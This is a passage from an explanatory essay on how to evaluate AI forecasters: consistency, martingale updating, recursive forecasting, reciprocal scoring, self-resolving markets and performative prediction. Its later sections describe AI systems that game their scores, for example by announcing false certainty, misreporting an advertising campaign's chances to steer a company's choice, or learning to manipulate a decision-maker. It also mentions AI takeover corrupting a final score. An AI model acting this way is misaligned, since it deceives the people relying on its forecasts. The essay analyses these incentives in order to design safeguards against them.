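| Nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

Perfect consistency was thus compatible with a gain of 2.8% or a loss of 4.0%. An example from the paper shows why forcing consistency does so little. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, although the second can't be more likely than the first. The nearest consistent pair is 45% and 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the correction worsens the first forecast, which was exactly right, but reduces the second's squared error by more. Moving to the nearest consistent set can never increase the total squared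 distance from the true probabilities, but it may reduce it only slightly, and it can worsen the one forecast that somebody cares about.

The reasoning matters because it can show which number to trust, such as when one forecast rests on a recent poll and the other on a guess. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning, the gain shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The full gain isn't due to consistency alone, since they also trained the model on the outcomes of earlier questions. Some of it could also come from leakage. They limited searches by date, which often fails to keep out later information, and a model that reads the research for several related questions has more chances to see a leaked answer.

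### How much an honest forecast should move

Forecasters who expect their forecast to rise from 30% to 35% by next month should already be saying 35%. Good forecasts often change a lot, but the expected change should be zero. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The property also fixes how much forecasts should move in total. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a country a 30% chance of testing a nuclear weapon by 2045. When the question resolves, the forecast becomes 1 or 0. The squared change is 0.7² = 0.49 three times in ten and 0.3² = 0.09 seven times in ten, so the average is

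0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

The squared changes in a forecast have the same average total whether it moves in one step or many. Squaring the whole change gives the sum of the squared steps plus products of each step with the later ones. If earlier steps don't help to predict later ones, those products average zero, so the sum of the squared steps equals the square of the whole change on average.

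For example, suppose there is a 40% chance that the country builds a uranium enrichment plant by 2030. The forecast would rise to 60% if it did and fall to 10% if it didn't, so the weighted average is still 30%. The expected squared change in 2030 is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. The remaining uncertainty, measured by *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.24 with the plant and 0.09 without it, or 0.15 on average. The two parts add up to 0.21.

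Evaluators can therefore run the test in 2030, 15 years before the question resolves. Averaged over many questions, the sum of squared changes so far should equal the fall in *p*(1 − *p*) so far. If the sum is larger, forecasts tend to swing back towards 50%, which suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news or was too confident at the start. If it is smaller, forecasts tend to keep drifting towards 0% or 100%, as happens when a forecaster is slow to take in news. One question isn't enough to show either pattern, because an honest forecaster's squared changes on it might add up to 0.09 or 0.49.

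Random variation can make a language model appear to overreact. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies this test to AI agents, shows that independent noise in each stated belief adds twice its variance to the expected movement at each step. If a model's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the noise adds 0.0018 per step. Over a hundred weekly forecasts, that would add 0.18, nearly as much as the expected movement of a 30% forecast. Averaging several runs before each update reduces the problem.

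Evaluators must also include questions that resolved early. In the earlier example of events with a 1% chance each month, an honest forecast for the year falls from 11.4% to 10.5% after one month without the event. If evaluators looked only at questions that are still open, all such forecasts would appear to drift down predictably. The rare jumps to 100% that balance this drift appear only in the resolved questions.

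A forecaster can pass the test without any knowledge. A forecast that stays at 50% until the answer arrives always moves by exactly 0.25, the expected amount. A forecaster who assigns the correct base rate to every question of a certain kind and ignores all news also passes on average.

### Predictable reasoning in language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes within a single answer. A language model often leans one way at the start of its reasoning and reaches a probability at the end. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each stage. They then fitted a line:

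change in belief = *a* + *M* × starting belief + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. A martingale would have a slope of zero. A positive slope means that models tend to move further towards an answer they initially favour, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that they tend to move away from it.

With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasting questions, so a starting belief 10 points higher predicted a change about 0.4 points higher at each step. The slope was steeper, at 0.103, for arguments from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, no combination had a slope significantly different from zero.

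Mistakes in reading the starting belief probably aren't the cause. If the judge overestimates a model's starting belief, that belief seems to fall afterwards, which lowers the measured slope. The true slopes may therefore be a little steeper than the measured ones.

On forecasting questions, combinations with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. But even combinations with slopes near zero scored only slightly better than 0.25, so the finding comes from models that could barely forecast, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4. He and colleagues found no such link when the models predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. They tested only reasoning and left how models respond to outside evidence for later work.

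*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gives a model a news item and compares the change in its forecast with the change in the human crowd's forecast, in both direction and size. This test can be run on the day the news breaks. It would catch a model that ignores an important announcement, but it would also penalize a model that understood the announcement better than the crowd.

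### Recursive forecasting

A developer who wants to reward a model for a good forecast about 2040 has to wait until then to know whether the forecast was good. In spring 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a possible solution, *Recursive forecasting*, in which a model predicts what it will predict at the next step. Each forecast is scored against the next one when that arrives, and only the last is scored against the outcome.

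Take an election three months away. The model forecasts 55% now, 62% after one month and 70% after two, and the candidate wins. The squared errors are:

- (0.55 − 0.62)² = 0.005, known after one month
- (0.62 − 0.70)² = 0.006, known after two months
- (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09, known after the election

We can see why to expect honest forecasts by reasoning backwards from the election. The last forecast scores best, on average, if it equals the candidate's true chance of winning given what is known by then. The forecast before it scores best if it equals the average of what the last one might be, which is the candidate's chance given what is known a month earlier. The same argument applies to the first forecast and to longer chains, so a forecast about 2040 could get its first score next year.

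A reader of the forum post *higher order forecasts* suggested the same kind of chain for prediction markets. Traders have little reason to tie up money until 2050, but they might bet on what next year's forecast for 2050 will be.

The idea is close to temporal-difference learning, a standard way of training AI systems to estimate how well a situation will turn out. After each step, the system moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

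new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × next value − old value)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment and γ discounts later rewards. The election example has no separate reward before the result and no discounting, so with α = 0.1 the first estimate would move from 0.55 to 0.557 once the second came in at 0.62. Temporal-difference learning uses many such corrections to improve a system's estimates. Arun, the recursive forecasting post's main author, instead wants to get honest answers from a model that can already forecast but cares only about rewards it will receive soon. In principle, this could work before any training if the model believes that the developer will score it this way.

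A small bias that every forecast shares can grow along the chain. Suppose the model is biased toward optimism and always adds 5 percentage points to the number that would score best. The candidate's true chance is 50%, and no news arrives.

| Forecast | Best answer without the bias | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| One month before the election | 50% | 55% |
| Two months before | 55% | 60% |
| Three months before | 60% | 65% |

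The same model would have forecast 55% if asked directly about the election three months ahead, but a chain of ten steps would take its forecast to 100%. Arun calculates that a simple bias like this grows by equal amounts under the Brier score but exponentially under the logarithmic score. Ignorance doesn't have to build up this way, because a model that can't predict the winner can forecast 50% at every step, and the chain then adds no further error.

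The growing bias makes the forecasts fall by 5 points a month on average. The updating test would find that drift across many chains, and training on each month's error could remove it. But a constant error can be detected only from the election result, because a model that predicts 80% every month when the true chance is 50% still gets perfect early scores.

The scheme therefore depends on the final measurement. Without it, as Arun notes, the model could predict anything as long as its later forecasts agreed. A poor measurement causes a similar problem. Suppose developers ask which method is best at detecting dangerous AI behaviour, and plan to settle the question by testing each method on AI models they have deliberately made to misbehave. The chain then rewards the model for naming the method that will do best on those models, even if that method would miss real cases. Questions about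 AI takeover are worse still, because the AI systems that took over might control the final score. The scheme also assumes that the forecasts don't affect the outcome.

The post is a proposal and reports no experiment. One reader suggested a simpler alternative, training a model on events that happened after its training data ended. The outcomes of those events are already known. The reader pointed out that the company Thinking Machines Lab had done roughly this. But such events usually span only a few months, so this training would not reward a forecast about 2040.

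### Scoring forecasters against one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. They split good forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person for getting close to the other group's median. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that this might produce honest answers because, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

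Forecasters could also converge on other answers. Suppose three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they all give the same answer, none of them gains by changing alone. Karger and colleagues show that forecasters will settle on the careful answer if they all know that at least one of them will do the work, and all expect careful work to lead to the same number.

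Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using facts that the other group won't have. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with quick answers. They asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for June 30, such as temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that its prizes would depend on accuracy, another that its prizes would depend on closeness to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a third that nobody would score its forecasts. On the main measure, the median person's standardised error was −0.53 in the first group, −0.52 in the second and −0.34 in the third, where lower is better. On a measure that used the full range of each forecast,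 reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes (p = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring therefore kept most of the benefit of scoring against outcomes, at least over less than four weeks and with superforecasters as the target.

A second study applied the method to questions that can't resolve, the kind it was designed for. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams never spoke to each other, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. They favoured a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to prevent over 40,000 deaths that year.

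Nobody can check those effects, but the teams also forecast total deaths. Their pooled median forecast was 280,000 for 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and 110,212 for 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by late September. The forecasters had read the same epidemiological models and news, which can lead people to agree on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. The poor forecasts of total deaths don't prove that the ranking of policies was wrong, but they show that the correlation of 0.83 provides little reassurance.

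This danger is greater for AI because copies of one model share blind spots. Models from different companies are somewhat better at checking one another, but they too learn from much of the same text.

### Markets that resolve themselves

A self-resolving market keeps the idea of scoring people against one another but lets each forecaster see the earlier forecasts. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people arrive one at a time and update the market's probability. After each update, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final forecast *r* then takes the place of the outcome. Someone who moved the market from *q* to *p* receives

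*r* × ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Moving the market from 40% to 60% earns 0.16 if the final forecast is 70% and loses 0.16 if it is 30%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters can't profit by all giving the same lazy answer.

The final forecaster has seen every earlier forecast and adds some new information, so the final forecast should be a reasonable stand-in for the truth when scoring the earlier ones. Two forecasters who agree on 95% earn more than two who agree on 60%, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. Forecasters further from the end have less influence on the final forecast, because many independent pieces of information will arrive after theirs. The last few could profit by misleading whoever comes next, so they get a flat fee instead of being paid by score.

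Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters start with the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly from them, and receive information whose errors are independent. Copies of one AI model might come closer than people to sharing a prior, but their shared mistakes would break the independence assumption.

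Experiments have tested similar designs. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews one in which people estimated the share of black balls in a collection. Markets without outcomes were as accurate as ordinary ones, though the participants may not have understood the difference. Slamka and colleagues ran another experiment, in which markets without outcomes did slightly worse. Neither experiment shows how such a market would do on a question about 2040, where traders may share a mistaken view of the world. The market would then pay honest traders for carrying that mistake into the final forecast.

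*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also notes that the last trader is extremely powerful, and that a market that doesn't check identities can't stop one person from making the last several trades. It adds that if there were two groups of traders, each with its own shared prior, the final price could depend on which group the last trader came from.

### Early indicators

The enrichment plant in the earlier example is an early indicator, a nearer event chosen because it bears on the distant question. Forecasts about the plant resolve in 2030, 15 years before the question about a nuclear test. *When Decay Meets Stakes* suggests building an "evidence ladder" by scoring public forecasts of such events and linking the events in causal chains to the distant outcome. The commitments in a long-term plan should stay reversible until the plan has passed these tests.

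A good indicator has an uncertain outcome, and learning that outcome would change the distant forecast a lot. The plant does well on both. Learning whether the country builds it should produce 0.06 of the forecast's expected movement of 0.21, or 29%. If the country were almost certain to build the plant, learning that it had done so would change the forecast little.

Scoring forecasts of an indicator doesn't test the assumed link between the indicator and the outcome. Suppose a second forecaster also puts the chance of the plant at 40% and of a nuclear test at 30%, but thinks building the plant would raise the chance of a test only to 35%, and not building it would lower the chance only to about 27%. Both forecasters get the same score in 2030. If the country builds the plant, the first will put the chance of a test at 60% and the second at 35%, and their scores give no reason to prefer either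 forecast. A consistency check doesn't help either, because both sets of numbers are consistent.

Indicators are more useful when forecasters who disagree about the distant future also disagree about what will happen soon. If one forecaster gives the plant 80% and another gives it 20%, and the country builds it, the odds that the first has the better view should rise fourfold. That helps with the nuclear question only if each forecaster's answers to both questions rest on the same view of the country. An evaluator can't assume they do, because in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on nearer questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risks.

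Someone also has to decide which indicators matter. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose using reciprocal scoring, which would test how well forecasters predict one another's judgments of which questions are most informative. But forecasters who share a wrong theory would also agree on the wrong indicators. It is safer to have people with opposing theories each name events that would change their minds, and to record beforehand how far those events would move their long-range forecasts. Evaluators could then at least check in 2030 whether the forecasters changed their minds as much as they said they would.

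## Predictions that change their own outcomes

Outcome scoring treats forecasts as separate from the events they predict, but people can change those events by acting on the forecasts. If newspapers report that a candidate will win an election comfortably, some of her supporters may stay at home, and some undecided voters may back her because she is expected to win. A forecast that was accurate when printed can then be wrong by polling day.

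Two 1954 papers showed that public predictions about society can be correct even when people react to them, which some scholars had concluded might be impossible. The social scientist Herbert Simon wrote one, and the economists Grunberg and Modigliani wrote the other, *The Predictability of Social Events*. If the public's reaction is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the result, there is at least one forecast that will come true if published.

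In *Reflexive Prediction*, a later reply to a critic, Grunberg and Modigliani trace the pessimistic view to an endless regress. A forecaster who allows for the public's reaction has to publish a different number, people react to that number too, and the forecaster has to adjust again. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if the newspapers forecast an even race, and every point they forecast above 50% lowers her share by half a point. If they publish 60%, she gets 55%. If they publish 55%, she gets 57.5%. But if they publish 56⅔%, she loses 3⅓ points and gets 56⅔%. A forecast that is still right after people have read it is called a fixed point.

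A graph of the resulting vote share against the published forecast shows why a fixed point must exist. The two are equal along the diagonal. The resulting share can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no gaps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. For elections with more than two candidates, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

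The proof doesn't give the newspapers a way to find the correct forecast. If every forecast point lowered the candidate's vote share by one and a half points instead of half a point, the correct forecast would be 54%. Newspapers that started at 60% and kept correcting themselves would go to 45%, then 67.5%, moving further from 54% each time. To find 54%, they would have to know how strongly voters react. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

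There may also be no correct forecast when the reaction to forecasts changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a government imposes social distancing only if the published chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing lowers the true chance from 80% to 20%. Any forecast above 50% is then too high because it triggers distancing, and any forecast of 50% or less is too low because the chance stays at 80%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a more extreme version in which distancing always prevents the outbreak.

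If the government instead became steadily more likely to act as the forecast rose from 45% to 55%, then a forecast of 50% would be correct. But the forecaster would have to announce almost exactly 50%, because announcing 51% would reduce the chance of an outbreak to 44%.

The outbreak example also shows that a useful forecast, one that may save many lives, can still score badly. If a forecaster announces 80% and this prompts the government to act, the response makes an outbreak less likely and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

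### Why certainty can score best

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* in 2020 for predictions that affect what they predict. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), parents learn that a model uses the number of books in a home to predict how well a child will do at school, so they buy more books. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the examples of share price forecasts, which influence traders, and climate forecasts, which influence policy.

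Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. When it does, a forecaster can get a better score by making the event easier to predict.

Suppose a popular AI system forecasts whether a hospital's fundraising appeal will reach its target. Donors prefer appeals that look likely to succeed, so announcing a probability *p* changes the true probability to

*q* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

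An honest forecast has to satisfy *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, and the only solution is 0.5. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*²

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Part due to the wrong number | Part due to chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
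| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only honest forecast gets the worst score in the table. A system optimized for the best score will announce either certain success or certain failure, and will be wrong by 20 percentage points. This error adds 0.04 to its Brier score, but the announcement also makes the event more predictable, which reduces the part of the score due to chance by 0.09.

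The two extreme forecasts get the same score, even though the appeal has an 80% chance of success after one and a 20% chance after the other, so the score does not favor the forecast that helps the hospital.

The logarithmic score reduces the problem but does not remove it. Its penalty for misplaced certainty has no limit, so the system would no longer forecast 100%. The system would score best by forecasting either about 84%, where the true chance would be 70%, or about 16%, where the true chance would be 30%.

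The incentive to lie is strongest when forecasts are self-fulfilling, but influence doesn't always reward lying. If the forecast discouraged donors instead, so that *q* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, the honest forecast of 50% would get the best Brier score, because moving towards certainty would make the announced and true probabilities diverge much faster.

### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

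*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that no scoring rule avoids the problem in general. For any strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast where another forecast scores better. This can happen even when raising the forecast by ten points changes the true probability by less than ten. If the public's reaction is drawn at random from a broad range of smooth possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

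They also limit how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, if *s* is the most the true probability changes per point of change in the forecast, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

|*p* − *q*| ≤ *s* × |*p* − 0.5|

Since *p* can't be more than 0.5 away from 0.5, the error is at most *s*/2. In the fundraising example, *s* is 0.6, so the limit is 30 points, and the actual error is 20.

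Weaker influence produces smaller errors. If *s* is 0.2 and the honest forecast is 70%, the best-scoring forecast is about 77%, which makes the true chance about 71%. The error of just over 5 points is exactly the limit in the formula, 0.2 times the distance from 77% to 50%. A reader might never notice an error this small, but it is larger than many of the gaps between leading systems on benchmarks.

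For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that can make the error as small as an evaluator likes, provided the evaluator knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But these rules reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. An AI model trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well only at the probabilities where accuracy is heavily rewarded. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same flaw, and that no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

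To see how large the errors might typically be, they generated 1,000 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. On average, these forecasts were 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the honest forecast, on a scale where two forecasters who are each certain of a different outcome are 1.41 apart. The simulations assume that forecasts strongly influence outcomes, about as much on average as in the fundraising example, so they don't show how wrong real forecasts are likely to be.

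In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Because of how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The newspaper could therefore honestly publish 10%, which would probably leave the bank safe, or 90%, which would probably cause a run. Both forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09.

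With the reaction that Oesterheld and colleagues specify, an AI that cared only about its Brier score would announce that a run is certain. The announcement would make the true chance of a run 94.6% and give the AI an expected score of 0.054, better than that of any honest forecast.

### Whether an AI system would exploit its influence

These calculations assume that a forecaster knows how people will react and chooses the forecast with the best expected score. Whether AI systems will behave this way depends largely on how developers train and select them.

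Training on recorded outcomes can have the opposite effect. Suppose the fundraising system announces 90% for many similar appeals, and 74% of them succeed. Its developer retrains it to match that result, so next time it announces 74%, and 64% succeed. With further retraining, the forecasts move to 64%, then 59%, and on towards 50%, where the forecast matches the resulting success rate. Each round of training treats the recorded outcomes as fixed and never rewards the system for having changed them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such training methods lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. In their model, a prediction market of many small traders also ends up close to a fixed point, because no single trader can move the price enough to profit from the public's reaction.

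*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a system might still learn to exploit its influence. It might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, taking into account reactions to the forecast. Developers might keep whichever models have the best records without asking how they got them. A model trained only on past events might learn to pursue good scores in general, and continue to do so after release, when its forecasts can affect the outcome.

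A leaderboard can cause such selection. Suppose an honest system and one that always announces certainty advised different hospitals. The honest system would have a Brier score of 0.25 and the dishonest one 0.20, so the dishonest one would rank higher. Scoring both on the same appeals would remove this advantage. Once donors had reacted to an announcement of 100%, the true chance would be 80%, and a rival that had privately forecast 80% would score 0.16, which is better than 0.20. ForecastBench and Metaculus reduce the problem by giving competing systems many of the same questions.

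### Forecasts that nobody reads

The simplest fix is to keep each forecast secret until its question resolves. The forecast then can't influence anyone, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works again. But nobody can act on a secret forecast, so this method is useful for testing forecasters, not for getting advice from them.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a compromise called a counterfactual oracle. A random device seals a small share of the forecasts, perhaps one in a hundred. The evaluator scores only the sealed forecasts, and people may read the rest. The system can't predict which forecasts will be sealed, so its best policy is always to give the probability that the event would happen if nobody read the forecast.

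This works well for the outbreak example. The system would announce the 80% chance that applies if the government gets no warning, and the government could then act on it. It works less well for the hospital. If the appeal has a 30% chance when donors see no forecast, the system will announce 30%, and that announcement will raise the true chance to 38%. Readers would have to remember that 30% was the chance if nobody saw the forecast.

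The proposal also makes scoring slow and expensive. If one forecast in a hundred is sealed, an evaluator needs 90,000 forecasts to score 900 questions. The evaluator must also leave some forecasts unread even when they matter. A government might accept that for routine questions but not for a possible pandemic.

The sealed forecast must stay secret, and the public must not be able to query another copy of the same model. Otherwise people will get nearly the same answer and react to it, so the outcome used for scoring won't come from a world without a forecast. The system must also be unable to affect the random device, and its objective must depend only on the forecasts that are scored.

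### Forecasts that depend on the response

A forecaster can instead give a separate forecast for each possible response. In the outbreak example, this conditional forecast would be 80% without social distancing and 20% with it. Both numbers stay correct whatever the government decides, even though no single forecast could have been correct. Boeken and colleagues give the example of climate scientists who predict global temperatures separately for several levels of future emissions.

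This works only if the condition captures every way in which the forecast affects the outcome. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home voluntarily, the chance of an outbreak will still depend on the forecast, even when the government's decision is known. The forecaster would then have to include this behavior in the condition, and the evaluator would have to measure it. Boeken and colleagues prove that if evaluators know only which factors affect which others, they need a condition that captures all of the forecast's effects on the outcome to be sure that a correct forecast exists.

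Even with complete separation, ordinary scoring rules can reward lies. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. In a version of it, a company asks an AI system how likely each of two advertising campaigns is to meet a sales target, then runs the one with the better forecast. The radio campaign has a 50% chance and the online campaign has a 25% chance.

If the system reports accurate probabilities, the company chooses radio and the system's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it falsely gives radio a 20% chance, the company chooses the online campaign, which halves the company's chance of meeting the target but improves the system's expected score to about 0.19. The system also looks perfectly calibrated, because the online campaigns to which it gives a 25% chance succeed a quarter of the time. The company never runs the radio campaign, so nobody tests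 the false 20%.

The same is true of a product that a business cancels because of a low forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions about how people respond to forecasts, no ordinary scoring rule that distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones can guarantee honest forecasts.

One way to test the missing forecasts is to sometimes choose at random. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that this can make honesty optimal if every option has some chance of being chosen and the evaluator gives more weight to rarely chosen options. If the company ran the less promising campaign one time in ten, the evaluator would multiply the score for that campaign's forecast by ten. Occasionally running the worse campaign might be acceptable in advertising, but Hudson points out that people often can't commit to choosing a sufficiently bad option at random, and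 may not know exactly how likely they are to choose each one.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and give each one its own score minus its rivals' average. The scores then add up to zero. If one forecaster makes the outcome easier to predict, its rivals benefit as much as it does.

Suppose two AI systems advise the company. One forecasts honestly, and the other falsely gives the radio campaign a 20% chance. Hudson has the company use the more favorable forecast for each campaign, so it still uses the 50% forecast for radio and chooses that campaign. The dishonest system's expected Brier score is 0.34, which is 0.09 worse than the honest system's 0.25.

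The liar can steer the company to the online campaign by claiming it has a 60% chance of success. But the company will then test that claim, and the liar's expected score will be 0.31, compared with about 0.19 for its honest rival. In both cases, the liar would have tied with its rival by telling the truth.

Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring, when all forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision-maker chooses the best option in every equilibrium and the forecasts about that option are honest. Forecasts about the other options can still be somewhat wrong. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all options and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

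The theory makes the strong assumption that everyone knows the true probabilities, but real forecasters know different things. If one system understood online advertising much better than its rival, it could expect to win whenever the company ran an online campaign, so it would have a reason to recommend one even if radio were better. Hudson calls this the main gap in the theory.

Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The networks predicted the results of each action, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. Training rewarded the networks for the effect of their predictions on that choice, so they could learn to manipulate the decision-maker.

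Networks trained without competition became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, partly because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy improved on both measures and the decision-maker continued to benefit. In one form of zero-sum training, each network made two slightly different predictions that competed with each other. When networks had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker, this form removed the behavior faster than training them in a world where they had no influence.

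The experiment shows that competition can work even when forecasters are imperfect, but it used a simple artificial world with known probabilities. Hudson says the next step is a test in a more complex environment, preferably with real data.

### Paying for good results, or removing luck from the score

Boeken and colleagues offer two other fixes. One is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out. If the company rewarded the system only when sales met the target, the system would have an incentive to get the company to choose radio. But it could do that by announcing 90% for radio and 10% for the online campaign, so the company would choose correctly without learning the right probability.

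They therefore add a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in expected results between the options. Otherwise, the system could earn more by recommending a worse option to collect the bonus. Suppose the company pays $1 for meeting the target, plus an accuracy bonus of 20 cents times one minus the Brier score. The honest system would earn an average of 65 cents, and the one that steers the company to the online campaign would earn about 41 cents.

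This repair requires a company that always follows the forecast and can say exactly what it wants. The company also has to know roughly how far apart the options are before it sees any forecasts. Saying what it wants is fairly easy when the goal is a sales target. A government choosing between economic policies would have to put a value on jobs, prices and many other things, and people who disagree about those values would disagree about how to score the forecaster.

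The other repair removes luck from the score. In the fundraising example, certainty scored well because it reduced the part of the Brier score due to chance. If the evaluator scored only the gap between the announced and true probabilities, the honest forecast of 50% would win. ForecastBench-Sim does the same thing by replaying a simulated world, but an evaluator can also estimate the gap from repeated real cases:

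estimated squared error = (*f* − *p*)² − *f*(1 − *f*)/(*n* − 1)

Here *p* is the forecast, *n* is the number of cases that received it and *f* is the share of those cases in which the event happened. The final term corrects for chance variation in a limited sample. If the system announces 100% for 100 similar appeals and 80 succeed, its estimated squared error is about 0.038. If it announces 50% and 50 succeed, the correction brings the estimate slightly below zero, to about −0.003, so the honest forecast now gets the better score.

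The formula works without separating the forecast from the outcome, provided that a correct forecast exists. It requires at least two comparable cases for each kind of response, and in practice many more for a precise estimate. An evaluator could use it for hospital appeals, loan repayments or traffic jams, but not for a presidential election or a war that will happen only once.

### How much influence forecasts have

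Most benchmark forecasts have almost no influence on the outcomes they predict. No forecast can change whether Abbeville is warmer next month, and few people who could affect a central bank's decision will read a benchmark entry about it. If raising a forecast from 0% to 100% changed the true probability by one percentage point, then by the formula above, the best-scoring forecast could be wrong by at most half a percentage point. An error that small can't explain any of the results on ForecastBench or in the Metaculus tournaments.

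These tests are fair because the system's predictions have little influence on the outcomes. For the same reason, an excellent record on them doesn't show that the system will be honest when people act on its answers.

A private forecast with one reader can be far more self-fulfilling than a public inflation forecast read by a million people, if that one reader controls the outcome. For example, the founder of a small company might ask an AI system how likely the company is to still exist in two years, and close it if the answer is below 20%. An answer of 15% would then guarantee that the company closes.

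Widely used systems add a different risk, because many people may get the same answer at once. Depositors who ask different advisers whether a bank is safe will hear different answers, but if most of them ask the same model, they may all decide to withdraw their money at the same time. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) writes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and finds it "not wholly reassuring" that some of the world's most powerful companies would control the systems that make them.

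Evaluators could measure this influence by publishing forecasts for a random half of a set of similar fundraising appeals, keeping the other forecasts secret, and comparing how many appeals in each half succeed. If appeals with published forecasts of 80% succeeded more often than those with secret forecasts of 80%, the difference would be the effect of publication. This would be much easier to do for loans or fundraising appeals than for rare events such as bank runs.

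### Changing the outcome to win a bet

Prediction markets give people a stronger reason to interfere, because a trader can bet on an outcome and then try to bring it about. The easiest way may be to change the official record that settles the bet rather than the event itself.

In April 2026, a trader on Polymarket bet $119 that the temperature in Paris on April 15 would rise above the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit. The bet depended on a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport, which recorded a sudden spike that day, and the trader made $21,398 in profit. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that no other station in the area recorded the spike, according to the analytics firm Bubblemaps, and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. Other traders speculated that somebody had used a hair dryer or a lighter on the sensor.

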